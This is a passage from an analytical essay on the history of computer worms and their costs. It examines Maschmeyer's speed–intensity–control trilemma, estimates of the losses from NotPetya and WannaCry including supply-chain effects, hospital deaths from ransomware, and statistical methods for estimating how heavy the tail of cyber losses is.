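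The consequences for Russia were modest. The United States imposed sanctions in 2018 and indicted six Russian officers in 2020, which Maschmeyer considers a significant penalty that the attackers had not foreseen. But Johansmeyer sees no meaningful public response from victims outside the conflict, and estimates that the harm to Russia's own economy was far too small to change its calculations. His estimate rests on a series of assumptions he admits are arbitrary, but even when he triples it, it stays below 0.05% of Russia's GDP. He concludes that governments worry too much about spillover. If he is right, states have less reason to hold back than NotPetya's fame would suggest.

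### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer's general explanation for why such operations go wrong is what he calls the subversive trilemma. Hacking, like spying, depends on secretly using a system that someone else designed and can take back if they discover the intruder. This limits an operation's speed (the time from the start of preparations to the effect), its intensity (the severity of the harm to each victim and the number of victims), and the hacker's control over the system and what happens to it. Improving one of these tends to worsen the other two.

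Faster preparation leaves less time to study the target, so mistakes and early discovery become more likely. Attacking more machines means more people might notice and more systems might react unexpectedly. Tighter control takes longer to build and usually means fewer victims. An attacker can maximize two of speed, scale and control only by giving up most of the third.

Maschmeyer tested the idea on five Russian operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017. Sandworm, a hacking group within Russian military intelligence, carried out four of them, including NotPetya. The group spent 31 months preparing an attack on Kyiv's electricity grid in December 2016, using malware that could in theory have damaged equipment permanently. The hackers overlooked that the grid's control systems reversed the order of network addresses, so some of their commands didn't reach their targets, and engineers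 restored power within 75 minutes. NotPetya took six months and did far more economic damage, but Sandworm could not control that damage.

His closest comparison is between NotPetya and BadRabbit, which Sandworm built largely from the same code and released in October 2017. BadRabbit's encryption was reversible, and it reached victims through a fake software update that they had to install. It took about twelve months to prepare and hit only around 200 targets. Sandworm had more control over BadRabbit, but the attack was slower and much less intense, as the theory predicts.

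The comparison with NotPetya is weaker than it looks, however. By Maschmeyer's own dates, work on BadRabbit began in September 2016, three months before work on NotPetya, so the hackers can't have spent all of those twelve months correcting NotPetya's mistakes. BadRabbit was smaller, but it's unclear whether it was better aimed, because 65% of its victims were in Russia, an odd result for the more controlled of the two attacks.

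The four worms allow a rough test of the theory outside Ukraine:

| | Preparation | Machines infected | Harm to each | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris | about a month | unknown, perhaps thousands | temporary overload | lost soon after release |
| Stuxnet | five years | about 100,000 | none without matching equipment | lost over spread, mostly kept over damage |
| WannaCry | about a month from leak to release | up to 10,000 an hour | encrypted files | ended by an outsider |
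| NotPetya | six months | perhaps 500,000 in Ukraine alone | destroyed data | lost |

This pattern is consistent with Maschmeyer's argument. The makers of three of the worms built them quickly and lost control of them, while the worm that took five years to build did its damage more or less where it was supposed to. Morris might have caught his error with a few more weeks of testing on a closed network.

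Stuxnet suggests that controlling where a worm spreads is different from controlling what it does when it gets there. Its makers failed to contain its spread but mostly succeeded in limiting what it damaged. The second kind of control matters more for preventing harm, because a worm that damages only specific targets can infect a hundred thousand machines and leave nearly all of them working. NotPetya's makers relied on limiting the spread, and when that failed, nothing else protected the machines it reached.

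The preparation times for WannaCry and NotPetya are also misleadingly short because they leave out the work that the NSA and Delpy had already done. Both attacks took more than five years if counted from the discovery of the Windows flaw. Maschmeyer's trade-off applies when an attacker's skills and tools stay the same, but the leak suddenly gave two attackers better tools. They gained speed and intensity without the usual trade-off, but no extra control. Anything else that made powerful exploits easy to get would presumably have a similar effect.

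Healey accepts the trade-offs but disputes how much they limit attackers. He would add secrecy as a fourth variable that attackers can trade against the others. More importantly for worms, he argues that Maschmeyer underrates attacks that reach many victims in a single operation, as Slammer and Conficker did. He also suspects that cyber operations have looked weak partly because states have so far chosen restraint, and that a government fearing for its survival might accept much greater risks.

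Maschmeyer (2022) replies in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that attacking on a large scale doesn't necessarily bring a large benefit. The more machines an attack reaches, the greater the risk of losing control, and the harder it is to say what the attacker gains. He asks what goal other than mayhem a state would achieve by shutting down the internet, and how it would avoid hurting itself as much as its rival. He thinks new technology, including AI, may change the terms of this trade-off but is unlikely to eliminate it.

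This is a good argument about how useful worms are to governments, which is what Maschmeyer set out to explain, but it is much less reassuring about harm. An attack that runs out of control may be worthless to the people who launched it and still be ruinous for everyone else. The trilemma discourages only attackers who need control, and some don't. Halstead and Righetti note that between 1998 and 2005 individual hackers regularly released worms that infected anywhere from thousands to tens of millions of systems, and few of those hackers can have had a strategic goal. Such attacks later declined because better security put them beyond most individuals' ability, not because hackers became reluctant.

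### The worms that nobody remembers

Morris, Stuxnet, WannaCry and NotPetya are famous largely because they escaped their makers' control, so they can't be used to estimate how often worms escape. Suppose programmers release 1,000 worms and ten escape. If all ten become famous, along with one in a hundred of the others, then about half of the famous worms will have escaped, compared with 1% of all worms. Anyone who judged from the famous ones alone would overestimate the risk of escape about fiftyfold.

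An attack can easily come to little, as NotPetya's forgotten relatives show. Nearly six weeks before NotPetya, the same attackers spread XData through the same tax software, M.E.Doc, and infected 134 victims. If ESET's explanation is right, XData stayed small mainly because M.E.Doc's developers had published a routine update the day before, which the attackers had not expected. BadRabbit caused brief, reversible disruption and then dropped out of the news. The first version of Code Red, an earlier worm, also had little effect.

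Sandworm's record in Ukraine is a somewhat fairer sample, because Maschmeyer included the group's failures. Of its four operations there, only NotPetya did serious damage far outside its target. But by his account NotPetya was also the only one that spread automatically, so there is only one case from which to judge how often worms escape. A study of this kind also can't include operations that nobody detected.

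Undetected operations bias the record in the other direction. An attacker who keeps a worm on target, does limited damage and removes the traces may never appear in any history. Stuxnet came to light because it had spread to Belarus, and if it had stayed inside Natanz, the engineers there might have gone on blaming their centrifuges. The public record is missing both the worms that failed at the start and the ones that worked as planned. The four histories show that a worm can do far more harm than its maker intended, but they can't be used to estimate how likely that is, because nobody knows how many worms of either kind are missing.

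## How infections turn into economic loss

The machines a worm disables are usually worth far less than the work that stops without them. After NotPetya, Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. Replacing the PCs would have cost $22.5 million at $500 each, the price Halstead and Righetti assume for a computer, but Maersk lost about $300 million. The number of infections is a poor guide to the damage from a worm, because most of it depends on how long businesses stay shut and whether their customers can go elsewhere.

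### From machines to businesses

Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, searched company filings and thousands of news articles for firms that NotPetya had hit directly. They found usable data for eight listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia. These companies reported $1.8 billion in losses, three quarters of it at Merck, FedEx and Maersk.

Maersk took ten days to rebuild its systems. Computers, phones and gates stopped working at its terminals in the Port of New York and New Jersey, so staff there used paper. The company still handled about 80% of its normal volume by hand, so it lost much less than it would have if work had stopped completely.

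Merck lost about $670 million in 2017 because the attack interrupted its manufacturing, research and sales. It couldn't fill orders for some products, and according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, it had to borrow HPV vaccine from the US government's emergency stockpile. FedEx lost about $400 million through TNT Express, its European delivery business. Six weeks after the attack, TNT's customers still faced delays and its staff were still doing much of the work by hand.

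The split between repair costs and lost business varied by company. Mondelez, a food company, lost $180 million, of which $84 million went to investigating the attack and restoring computer systems. Nuance, which transcribes medical dictation for hospitals, lost $92 million, of which only $24 million went to the same work. The advertising group WPP lost $15 million, partly because it had never fully integrated its systems.

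Even these company figures are uncertain. An article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative puts the loss at $1 billion for FedEx and, using insurance data, about $1.7 billion for Merck, both around two and a half times the figures above. FedEx was also spending heavily to integrate TNT, which it had bought the year before. In its annual report, quoted in Cyber Security Hub's *NotPetya Cyber Attack Costs Maersk At Least $200M*, FedEx gave both the integration and the attack as reasons for weaker results, so an outsider could easily attribute too much of the decline to the worm.

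### From businesses to their customers

Crosignani and colleagues estimated how much the disruption at the eight companies cost the firms they traded with. They identified 233 customers and 320 suppliers from a database of business relationships, then compared the change in these firms' profits after the attack with the change at firms of similar size in the same industry and country that had no link to the eight.

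Their example is two American medical equipment makers, one that ships with Maersk and one that ships with Evergreen. The worm infected Maersk through its Ukrainian subsidiary but did not infect Evergreen. Neither customer could influence this, so if their profits diverge afterwards, the attack is a likely cause. Profits at customers of infected and uninfected companies had followed similar trends before 2017, which makes the comparison more credible.

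After the attack, customers' yearly profits before interest and tax fell by 1.3% of their assets relative to the comparison group, or about a quarter of the median firm's profit. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1% to 2.5% of assets. Profits at the eight companies' suppliers fell less, perhaps because the suppliers could still deliver their goods or sell them to someone else, and that fall could easily be due to chance. There was no significant effect on the customers' own customers.

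Customers' losses depended heavily on whether they had alternative suppliers. Those with five or more suppliers in the affected industry lost nothing on average, while those with one to four lost 2.9% of their assets. Losses were also larger when the product was specialised and therefore hard to replace.

*Interconnected and resilient*, a study of AI-driven cyberattacks and global trade, predicts the widest effects when attackers hit an industry that many others buy from. It cites the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline, which disrupted trucking and air travel.

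Most of the customers in the NotPetya study got through the disruption by spending cash reserves and drawing more on existing credit lines, at higher interest rates. They did not significantly cut jobs or investment. Many quickly found additional suppliers, and by 2018 they were more likely to have dropped the affected supplier. But as Crosignani and colleagues point out, the disruption was temporary and came during an economic expansion. Firms that couldn't borrow would have struggled more, so a similar worm during a banking crisis might do more lasting harm.

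### How solid is the $7.3 billion?

The study's best-known result is that customers lost $7.3 billion in profits, four times the direct loss. The researchers call this a conservative estimate. They calculated it by combining the 1.3% result with the average size and profitability of customers in each of four size groups.

If each customer's profits fell by 1.3%, the paper's published averages would give a total loss of almost exactly $7.3 billion. In the comparison, however, profits fell by an amount equal to 1.3% of *assets*, which is much larger. Applied to the same averages, that would be about $118 billion a year, or a fifth of all the customers' profits. It is hard to believe that a few weeks of trouble at eight suppliers did that much damage.

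This is probably because the comparison gives every customer equal weight. It describes a typical firm reasonably well, but the largest quarter of the customers owned about four fifths of the assets. When a single supplier fails, a very large company is unlikely to lose as large a share of its assets as a small one. The study is good evidence that customers lost money, especially those with few alternative suppliers, but much weaker evidence for any particular estimate of the total loss.

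The damage may also have spread in other ways. Gofman (2020), who discussed the paper at a Federal Reserve conference, pointed out that a company in trouble may offer its customers less credit, and that its computer systems can be linked to those of its trading partners. If some customers had computer trouble too, the resulting losses would be counted in the comparison as supply-chain losses.

### Private losses and losses to society

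Adding the $1.8 billion and the $7.3 billion gives $9.1 billion, which Halstead and Righetti treat as the best available starting point for a global total. The sum mixes different things, because the first figure includes lost revenue and repair costs while the second is lost profit. (Their main text mistakenly calls the second figure revenue as well, although their appendix gets it right.)

Lost revenue can greatly overstate the loss to society. Suppose a customer who would have paid Maersk $1,000 to move a container pays Evergreen $1,000 instead. Evergreen gains the revenue Maersk loses, so society loses only whatever the delay and the switch cost. Sales can also be delayed rather than lost. The skincare company Beiersdorf reported that €35 million of sales had slipped from one quarter into the next. Money spent on cleaning up infected computers does reflect a loss to society, because the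 labour it pays for can't be recovered.

Comparing customers with their competitors creates a similar problem. If a medical equipment maker that relied on Maersk lost orders to one that used Evergreen, the gap between them widens both because the first sold less and because the second sold more, and only part of the gap is a loss to society. Halstead and Righetti don't think competitors' gains offset all of the reported damage, but they find it difficult to say how large those gains were.

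The $9.1 billion also excludes Ukrainian and Russian firms, government agencies, hospitals and private companies, because Crosignani and colleagues lacked comparable financial data for them. They dropped the law firm DLA Piper and the French building-materials company Saint-Gobain because they had no suitable records of those companies' customers and suppliers. Ukraine had about three quarters of the infections. Halstead and Righetti estimate that including it, after allowing for lower incomes there, would raise the global total to roughly $17 billion.

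Dollar figures understate Ukraine's share of the harm. Wages and profits there were low, so widespread damage could add little to the global total, and losing $1,000 hurts a poor household or business more than a rich one. Income per person in the other affected countries was 10 to 20 times higher. A Ukrainian official said that about 10% of the country's computers failed on the day of the attack and that half of those were beyond repair.

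### Other estimates for NotPetya

The usual estimate of NotPetya's cost, $10 billion, comes from Tom Bossert, who was the White House's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack. No public calculation supports it. In *Rewriting History*, a survey of published loss estimates for major cyber events, Johansmeyer (2026) nevertheless considers it the most credible figure for NotPetya, partly because it falls within a narrow range of $8 billion to $10 billion. The $8 billion figure was an off-the-cuff remark that Johansmeyer himself had made at an insurance workshop, so its closeness to Bossert's figure adds very little support for either.

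He excludes as outliers the $3 billion and $57 billion given in *Systemic Cyber Risk and Aggregate Impacts* (Welburn and Strong, 2021). The paper estimates how one firm's stoppage spreads through the economy, using an input-output model, which tracks how much each industry buys from the others. Standard models of this kind assume that buyers can't replace a missing input. That is often wrong, as the customers with five or more suppliers show, so the top of the range may well be too high. But the range comes from an explicit model, and being far from a number without a published calculation is not a good reason to discard it.

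Ukraine's finance minister, Oleksandr Danyliuk, said that the NotPetya attack might have cost the country up to 0.5% of GDP, or about $560 million. In *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks*, Johansmeyer traces this figure to a news report that no longer seems to be available and finds no method behind it. The minister apparently offered it as his boldest assumption, but researchers often repeat it as a central estimate. The head of Ukraine's cyber police, quoted in the same Ukrainian article as the minister, called such calculations "rather arbitrary".

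Halstead and Righetti use the minister's figure for a cross-check. Dividing $560 million by 500,000 infected Ukrainian computers gives about $1,100 per infection. They then scale this by GDP per person, so an infection in Germany, where GDP per person was 17 times higher, costs 17 times as much. Adding up all affected countries gives $2.6 billion. They reasonably trust this estimate less than the supply-chain study, since it combines a politician's upper guess with one expert's extrapolation of the number of infections.

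| Source | Estimated loss | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| White House | $10 billion | an official's statement, with no published calculation |
| Crosignani and colleagues | $9.1 billion | reports from eight firms and a comparison of their customers with similar firms; excludes Ukraine |
| Halstead and Righetti, adjusted | about $17 billion | the figure above, plus an allowance for Ukraine |
| Welburn and Strong | $3 billion to $57 billion | a model of how losses spread between industries |
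| Halstead and Righetti, cross-check | $2.6 billion | the minister's guess, scaled by income |
| Ukrainian finance minister | up to $560 million, Ukraine only | no known method |

Some of the differences between published figures are due only to inflation. The White House's $10 billion figure is $11.9 billion in 2023 dollars and about $13 billion in 2025 dollars.

Known victims' losses do not easily add up to $10 billion. Johansmeyer's tally for the Irregular Warfare Initiative reaches $4.9 billion including Ukraine, and replacing its figures for Merck and FedEx with the lower ones from the supply-chain study would cut that to about $3.3 billion. Losses at the victims' customers could account for much of the gap, as could losses at smaller victims that never published a figure.

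The number of infections gives another rough check on the $10 billion estimate. If Ukraine lost $560 million, losses elsewhere would have to average about $57,000 for each of the roughly 165,000 infected machines to bring the total to $10 billion. Maersk lost about $6,100 for each machine it reinstalled. If the other foreign victims lost as much per machine, and their customers lost four times that amount, the global total would be between $5 billion and $6 billion. The infection count is too uncertain to make this check conclusive, but $10 billion looks more like a plausible round number than a measurement, and the true figure could be a third of it or nearly twice as much.

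### WannaCry and the English health service

The loss estimates for WannaCry are less well supported. Johansmeyer uses an estimate of $4 billion from the risk-modelling firm Cyence, while Reuters (2017) reported $8 billion two months after the attack. Halstead and Righetti traced both figures to Cyence but couldn't find the calculation behind either.

The best data come from the National Health Service in England, but estimates of what WannaCry cost it range from £5.9 million to £92 million, mainly because they count different things. The lower figure comes from *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur et al., 2019), which values the admissions, emergency visits and outpatient appointments that infected hospitals lost during the week of the attack. It leaves out family doctors and the cost of repairing computers. The health department's estimate of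 £92 million covers the whole service, and about £73 million of it is IT spending, nearly all in the weeks after the attack. Some of that money presumably paid for overdue security improvements.

These two estimates are about 0.01% and 0.1% of the NHS budget in England. If the world economy had lost the same shares, the global cost would have been between $4.4 billion and $68 billion. But the NHS was one of the best-known victims because the worm disrupted it so badly, so most of the world probably lost a much smaller share. Halstead and Righetti's best guess from the hospital data is about $1 billion, and they have little confidence in it.

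Multiplying WannaCry's 230,000 infections by $17,000, the estimated cost of each NotPetya infection, gives an upper limit of about $4 billion for WannaCry's total cost. WannaCry probably cost less per machine because it did less damage to the system and victims could sometimes recover their files. The limit also depends on the estimate of NotPetya's total cost. If NotPetya cost $5 billion instead of $10 billion, the limit for WannaCry would fall to about $2 billion.

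### Deaths

Ghafur and colleagues found no increase in deaths at the infected hospitals, although total admissions fell by 6%. They warn that mortality is a crude measure of harm to patients. The disruption lasted about a week, so a small rise in deaths would have been hard to detect. Patients whose condition worsened because of a cancelled appointment might also have died much later or survived in poorer health.

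Later research does find deaths from ransomware attacks. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay (2023) matched attacks on American hospitals with records from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Normally, about three in 100 Medicare patients die during a hospital stay. Among those already in hospital when an attack began, about four in 100 died. The researchers estimate that such attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. The total for all patients would be higher.

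Individual deaths are much harder to attribute. In 2020 a woman died after her ambulance was diverted from a Düsseldorf hospital dealing with a ransomware attack, but German prosecutors concluded that they could not show the attack had caused her death. In 2024 ransomware disabled Synnovis, which ran laboratory tests for a London hospital trust. The trust acknowledged in 2025 that a long wait for a blood test during the disruption had contributed to a patient's death.

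Hospitals can often limit the harm by sending patients to neighbouring hospitals, but this puts pressure on those hospitals. Dameff and colleagues (2023) studied two emergency departments in San Diego while ransomware disrupted four nearby hospitals. Both departments had working computers, yet they saw more patients, longer waits and more suspected strokes. A worm that disabled most of a region's hospitals at once would leave many patients with nowhere to go, so the death toll could rise faster than the number of hospitals affected. WannaCry was too brief and badly disrupted too few hospitals to test this.

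Economic loss is therefore a poor proxy for casualties. NotPetya cost billions of dollars, mostly by stopping deliveries, factories and offices, but has no well-documented death toll, while attacks on single hospitals that caused far smaller losses have probably killed dozens of people. Using worms to forecast mass casualties requires explaining how an attack would kill people, for instance by shutting down emergency care across a region, and estimating how many would die. No rise in deaths was measured after WannaCry, but a longer outbreak might do more harm.

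## What recorded losses say about the tail

One event can't show how heavy a tail is. The tail index describes how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger, so estimating it takes a long list of losses. Most of the lists researchers use consist of ordinary incidents at single organisations, such as stolen customer records and fraudulent payments. The studies all find that very large losses are far more common than an exponential distribution would predict. But their estimates of the tail index fall on both sides of 1, so they differ on whether the average loss is finite. Much of this difference comes from the loss size at which each study starts the tail.

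### The Hill estimator

The best-known method is the Hill estimator, which the statistician Bruce Hill published in 1975. It has four steps:

1. Choose a threshold u and keep the k losses above it.
2. Divide each of these losses by u and take the natural logarithm.
3. Average the k logarithms.
4. Divide 1 by the average.

In symbols, the estimated tail index is

a = k / [ln(x₁/u) + ln(x₂/u) + … + ln(xₖ/u)]

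Suppose the threshold is $1 million and three losses exceed it: $2 million, $5 million and $20 million. The natural logarithms of their ratios to the threshold are 0.69, 1.61 and 3.00. Their average is 1.77, and the estimated index is the reciprocal, 0.57.

This works because, if losses above u follow a power law, ln(x/u) is exponentially distributed with mean 1/a. The standard error is about a/√k, or 0.33 in the example. Estimating an index near 1 to within 0.05 with 95% confidence requires about 1,500 losses above the threshold.

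Choosing the threshold is the hard part. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues describe the trade-off in *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity*. A high threshold leaves few losses, which makes the estimate erratic, while a low one lets in ordinary losses that don't follow the power law and bias the result. Analysts often plot the estimate against the threshold and look for a range where it stays roughly constant. The Hill estimator also doesn't test whether the losses follow a power law, since it gives a positive index for any list of losses, even one from an exponential distribution.

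### Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution

The other standard method can detect a light tail. Analysts again choose a threshold u, but they subtract it from each larger loss and fit a curve called the generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses. Under this curve, the chance that an excess is larger than y is

(1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale of the excesses and ξ sets the shape of the tail. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with index a = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, and if it is negative, losses have a maximum. Analysts usually pick the values of β and ξ that make the recorded losses most probable, a method called maximum likelihood.

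A theorem from the 1970s justifies using this curve. For nearly all common distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. The theorem doesn't give that threshold, so this method's results also depend on the threshold chosen.

Some papers use "tail index" for ξ instead of 1/ξ. A value of 0.81 in such a paper corresponds to a tail index of about 1.2 as defined here, so the mean is finite.

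### Three sets of data

In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2010) measured each incident by the number of people whose personal data an organisation lost. They found a tail index of 0.7 ± 0.1, which stayed stable even though losses grew rapidly until July 2006 and then levelled off. At that index, doubling the period covered would typically multiply the total loss by about 2.7.

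In *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, Malavasi, Peters and colleagues studied dollar losses from 3,792 cyber incidents between 2008 and 2020. The data came from Advisen, an American company that collects reports of incidents from news media, regulators and other public sources, and they used only incidents for which they had both a loss and details of the affected company. Hill estimates were mostly below 0.5 for every type of incident and every industry, so they concluded that cyber losses generally have an infinite mean.

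Peters and colleagues tried several other estimators on the same database, one industry at a time. Maximum likelihood gave indices between 0.09 and 0.38. These can't describe large losses correctly, because the threshold in each industry was its smallest recorded loss, which was $1 in the information industry. A power law with an index of 0.09 starting at $1 would put about 15% of that industry's losses, or roughly 100 of the 668 on record, above $1 billion. In a similar extract from the database, only about eight of 4,667 losses across all industries were that large.

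The researchers doubted the largest records because losses of a billion dollars or more tend to be rounded, and some include legal awards that the company may never pay in full. They therefore also used a version of the Hill estimator that leaves out the largest losses. The results still varied a lot depending on how many losses they left out and how many they kept.

The evidence for a finite mean comes mainly from France. In *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz analysed cybercrime complaints to the Gendarmerie Nationale, the police force that covers rural and suburban areas. Nearly 61,000 complaints between July 2015 and April 2019 included an amount, with a median of €522 and a maximum of about €8 million. The researchers fitted one curve to all the amounts, with a generalized Pareto tail above €10,000, and got a tail index of 1.24.

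With the same threshold, however, the Hill estimate is 1.04 and the ordinary maximum-likelihood estimate is 1.02. The published 95% ranges for both include 1. Dacorogna and colleagues prefer their own figure because their curve fits the very largest amounts better. They also report Hill estimates for higher thresholds, which support a finite mean more clearly:

| Share of complaints above the threshold | Hill estimate of the tail index |
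|---|---|
| 3.4% | 1.04 |
| 2.5% | 1.17 |
| 0.55% | 1.37 |
| 0.4% | 1.47 |
| 0.23% | 1.61 |

The highest threshold leaves about 140 complaints, enough to estimate the index at roughly 1.3 to 1.9. It therefore seems safe to conclude that losses in these complaints have a finite mean. That conclusion doesn't carry over easily to worms, since 87% of the complaints were about fraud and most came from individuals, who have much less to lose than a multinational company.

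### How a finite mean can look infinite

The French index rises steadily with the threshold, whereas it would stay about the same if losses followed an exact power law. This suggests that losses thin out faster the larger they get, as they would under a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. A lognormal distribution has a heavy tail, but its mean is always finite.

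Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) fitted a lognormal distribution to the sizes of data breaches in *Hype and Heavy Tails*. According to Dacorogna and colleagues, *What Are the Actual Costs of Cyber Risk Events?* (Eling and Wirfs, 2019) modelled 1,579 cyber incidents from a database of operational losses, using a lognormal curve for ordinary losses and a power law for the largest.

*The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues, 2022) fitted a lognormal curve to 4,667 losses from the Advisen database. The curve has a median of $108,000 and a mean of $16.8 million. These two numbers determine the share of losses that should exceed any given size and the value the Hill estimator would give on an unlimited number of losses from this curve.

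| Threshold | Recorded losses above it | Lognormal curve | Hill index on losses from the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 15% | 18% | 0.58 |
| $10 million | 5% | 7.7% | 0.70 |
| $100 million | 1.4% | 1.6% | 0.88 |
| $1 billion | 0.17% | 0.20% | 1.08 |

The curve matches the recorded losses fairly well, even above $1 billion. Its mean is $16.8 million by construction, but an analyst who used any threshold up to $100 million would get a tail index below 1 and conclude that the mean was infinite. At a threshold of $100,000, the index would be only 0.39.

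A low threshold probably explains much of the infinite-mean result in the American data. Malavasi and colleagues used a negligible threshold for most types of incident when they fitted generalized Pareto distributions. For network and website disruption, the type that includes worms, they treated all 159 losses as part of the tail, including one of $600. A tail index estimated this way mostly describes small and medium-sized losses.

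The lognormal curve isn't proven either. Eight losses above $1 billion are too few to distinguish it from a power law with an index of about 0.9, which would match the recorded shares above $100 million and $1 billion equally well. The two curves give nearly the same probability for losses above $10 billion. At $1 trillion, a size of loss that nobody has recorded, the power law gives a probability more than ten times higher.

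The average loss is hard to measure even if it is finite. Shevchenko and colleagues report a mean about 160 times the median, but that mean appears to come from their fitted curve. The averages they publish for each type of incident work out to about $10.8 million overall, or 100 times the median. With such a heavy tail, it is normal for the recorded average to fall below the fitted mean, because a few thousand losses will usually include too few of the very largest ones. The top 0.5% of losses, some 23 incidents, added up to about as much as all the others.

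### Records, dollars and missing losses

An index for stolen records doesn't translate directly into an index for money. If losing ten times as many records costs only five times as much, Maillart and Sornette's index of 0.7 for records becomes an index of 1.0 for dollars, the borderline between an infinite and a finite mean. The true relationship is unclear. Some earlier research found that costs rise regularly with the number of records, but Shevchenko and colleagues found no clear pattern in the Advisen data.

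Treating every record as equally expensive can give absurd results. In 2023 hackers stole data from many organisations that used the file-transfer program MOVEit. Published estimates of the damage, which multiply the number of stolen records by $165, run as high as $15.8 billion. Johansmeyer points out that the same method would give Wilton Re, a fairly small insurer, a loss of about $198 million, or nearly 80% of its life and health premiums for the previous year. Several insurers told him they thought the total for all victims was below $1 billion.

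Missing data can also bias the estimated index. Only 3.5% of the incidents in the Advisen database include a loss figure, and large losses are probably easier to find because they attract news coverage and lawsuits. If the chance that a loss has a published figure doubles with each tenfold increase in its size, the estimated index will be 0.3 too low.

Insurance claims understate losses that exceed policy limits. If a policy pays at most $10 million, the insurer pays $10 million whether the customer lost $11 million or $1 billion. An analyst who treated payments as losses would see a tail that stops at the policy limits. Claims are useful for estimating what an insurer will pay, but analysts need to correct for the limits before using claims to estimate how much its customers might lose.

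The French police data avoid some of these problems but have others. Officers enter the amounts by hand, and Dacorogna and colleagues checked the 1,100 largest individually. The most common error was a missing decimal point, which turned €500.00 into €50,000. Victims also tend to give round numbers, so the same amounts recur across many complaints. Most victims never file a complaint; one estimate for ransomware is about 250 attacks for every complaint.

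There is also no clear trend over time. The number of incidents in the Advisen database falls after 2016 in all of the most affected industries, but Shevchenko and colleagues attribute this to reporting delays. In the French data, the number of complaints above €10,000 showed no obvious trend over nearly four years. Malavasi and colleagues found that trends in the size of losses differed by type of incident. For network and website disruption, the general scale of losses rose, but the tail index did not change significantly.

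### Firm size and spreading

The heavy tail in these databases may come from some organisations being much bigger than others, and not from spreading. Maillart and Sornette explain their index of 0.7 entirely by differences in organisation size.

They start from Zipf's law, under which the share of organisations larger than size S is proportional to 1/S. They also found that the largest possible loss at an organisation grows as S^1.3, so a loss of V records requires an organisation whose size is at least proportional to V^(1/1.3). The share of organisations that large is proportional to 1/V^(1/1.3), or about 1/V^0.77. This gives a tail index of 0.77, within the margin of error of the measured 0.7.

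This argument doesn't involve attacks spreading from one organisation to another. A burglar who robbed companies at random, one at a time, could produce the same tail. The branching process described earlier also produces a heavy tail, with an index of 0.5, but for a different reason. We can't tell from an index of 0.6 or 0.7 which mechanism was at work.

If the tail reflects firm size, the worst loss from a worm is roughly the most that the largest firm could lose. If it reflects spreading, the worst loss depends on how many firms share a weakness, and their combined loss could be far larger than any one of them could suffer alone.

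The Advisen database contains very few incidents that could help settle this. Only 12 of the 4,667 losses that Shevchenko and colleagues studied fall into its two categories for attacks that hit many organisations at once. Eleven were large-scale data breaches or identity thefts. Their average loss was $469 million, over 40 times the average for all incidents, and together they make up about a tenth of all the money lost. The twelfth was a widespread disruption that cost $390,000. Attacks on many organisations can produce some of the largest losses, but nearly all the examples are thefts of data, and 12 are too few to fit a curve to.

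A list of losses by company also splits up the events that matter most here. NotPetya would appear as separate losses at Merck, FedEx, Maersk and others. Even a perfect estimate of the tail of those company losses would not be enough to estimate a worm's total damage, which also depends on how many companies it hits.

### Twenty-four large events

The most direct evidence comes from Johansmeyer, who collected published loss estimates for 24 cyber events between 1998 and 2024 that each affected many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. The estimates total $356 billion, an average of $14.8 billion per event.

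He doesn't sort the events by how they spread, but this is easy to do for most of them:

| Type of event | Number | Loss | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worms that spread mainly by email | 9 | $280 billion | 79% |
| Worms that spread mainly over networks | 7 | $45 billion | 13% |
| Storm Worm and the Chernobyl virus | 2 | $20 billion | 6% |
| Everything else | 6 | $11 billion | 3% |

The network worms are Code Red, Nimda, Slammer, Sasser, Conficker, WannaCry and NotPetya, although Nimda also spread by email. Storm Worm is hard to classify because, despite its name, it behaved more like a program sent as spam from machines that were already infected. Even without it, network and email worms account for 91% of the total. Two email worms, SoBig in 2003 and MyDoom in 2004, together account for 41%, at about $73 billion each.

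The selection of incidents partly explains why self-spreading malware appears to cause the largest losses. Johansmeyer left out incidents with a single victim, which excluded most of those that could have caused losses as large as the worms did. The email worms also usually needed people to open an attachment, so they are a weaker precedent for an attack that spreads with no help from users. The worms in the second row, which could spread without that help, caused about an eighth of the total.

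The Hill estimator gives very different answers on this list depending on the threshold:

| Threshold | Events above it | Tail index | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.8 billion | 24 | 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.69 |
| $2 billion | 17 | 0.57 | 0.30 to 0.85 |
| $5.2 billion | 10 | 0.61 | 0.23 to 1.00 |
| $13 billion | 9 | 1.27 | 0.44 to 2.09 |

The first three thresholds imply an infinite mean. The fourth implies a finite one, but its range is too wide to rule out an index below 1. The estimate doubles between the third and fourth rows, although the only event that drops out is NotPetya, listed at exactly $13 billion. No event cost between $5.2 billion and $13 billion, so moving the threshold across that gap changes the estimate a great deal but adds almost no information.

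The lowest index, 0.5, may be too low. If losses above $0.8 billion followed a power law with that index, two or three of the 24 events should have cost more than SoBig's $73 billion. None did, which would have about a 7% chance of happening under that power law. The list is probably also missing events near the bottom of the range, since Johansmeyer says that smaller events tend to get little public attention, and missing small events make the estimated index too low. Both points suggest that the tail is lighter than an index of 0.5 implies, as in the French data, but neither is conclusive with so few events.

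The difference has a large effect on estimates of extreme losses. With an index of 0.5 from $0.8 billion upwards, about one event in 35 would cost more than $1 trillion. With an index of 1.27 from $13 billion upwards, about one in 650 would. Both figures assume that the cost of a cyberattack has no upper limit, and neither is an estimate of how many such events to expect in a year.
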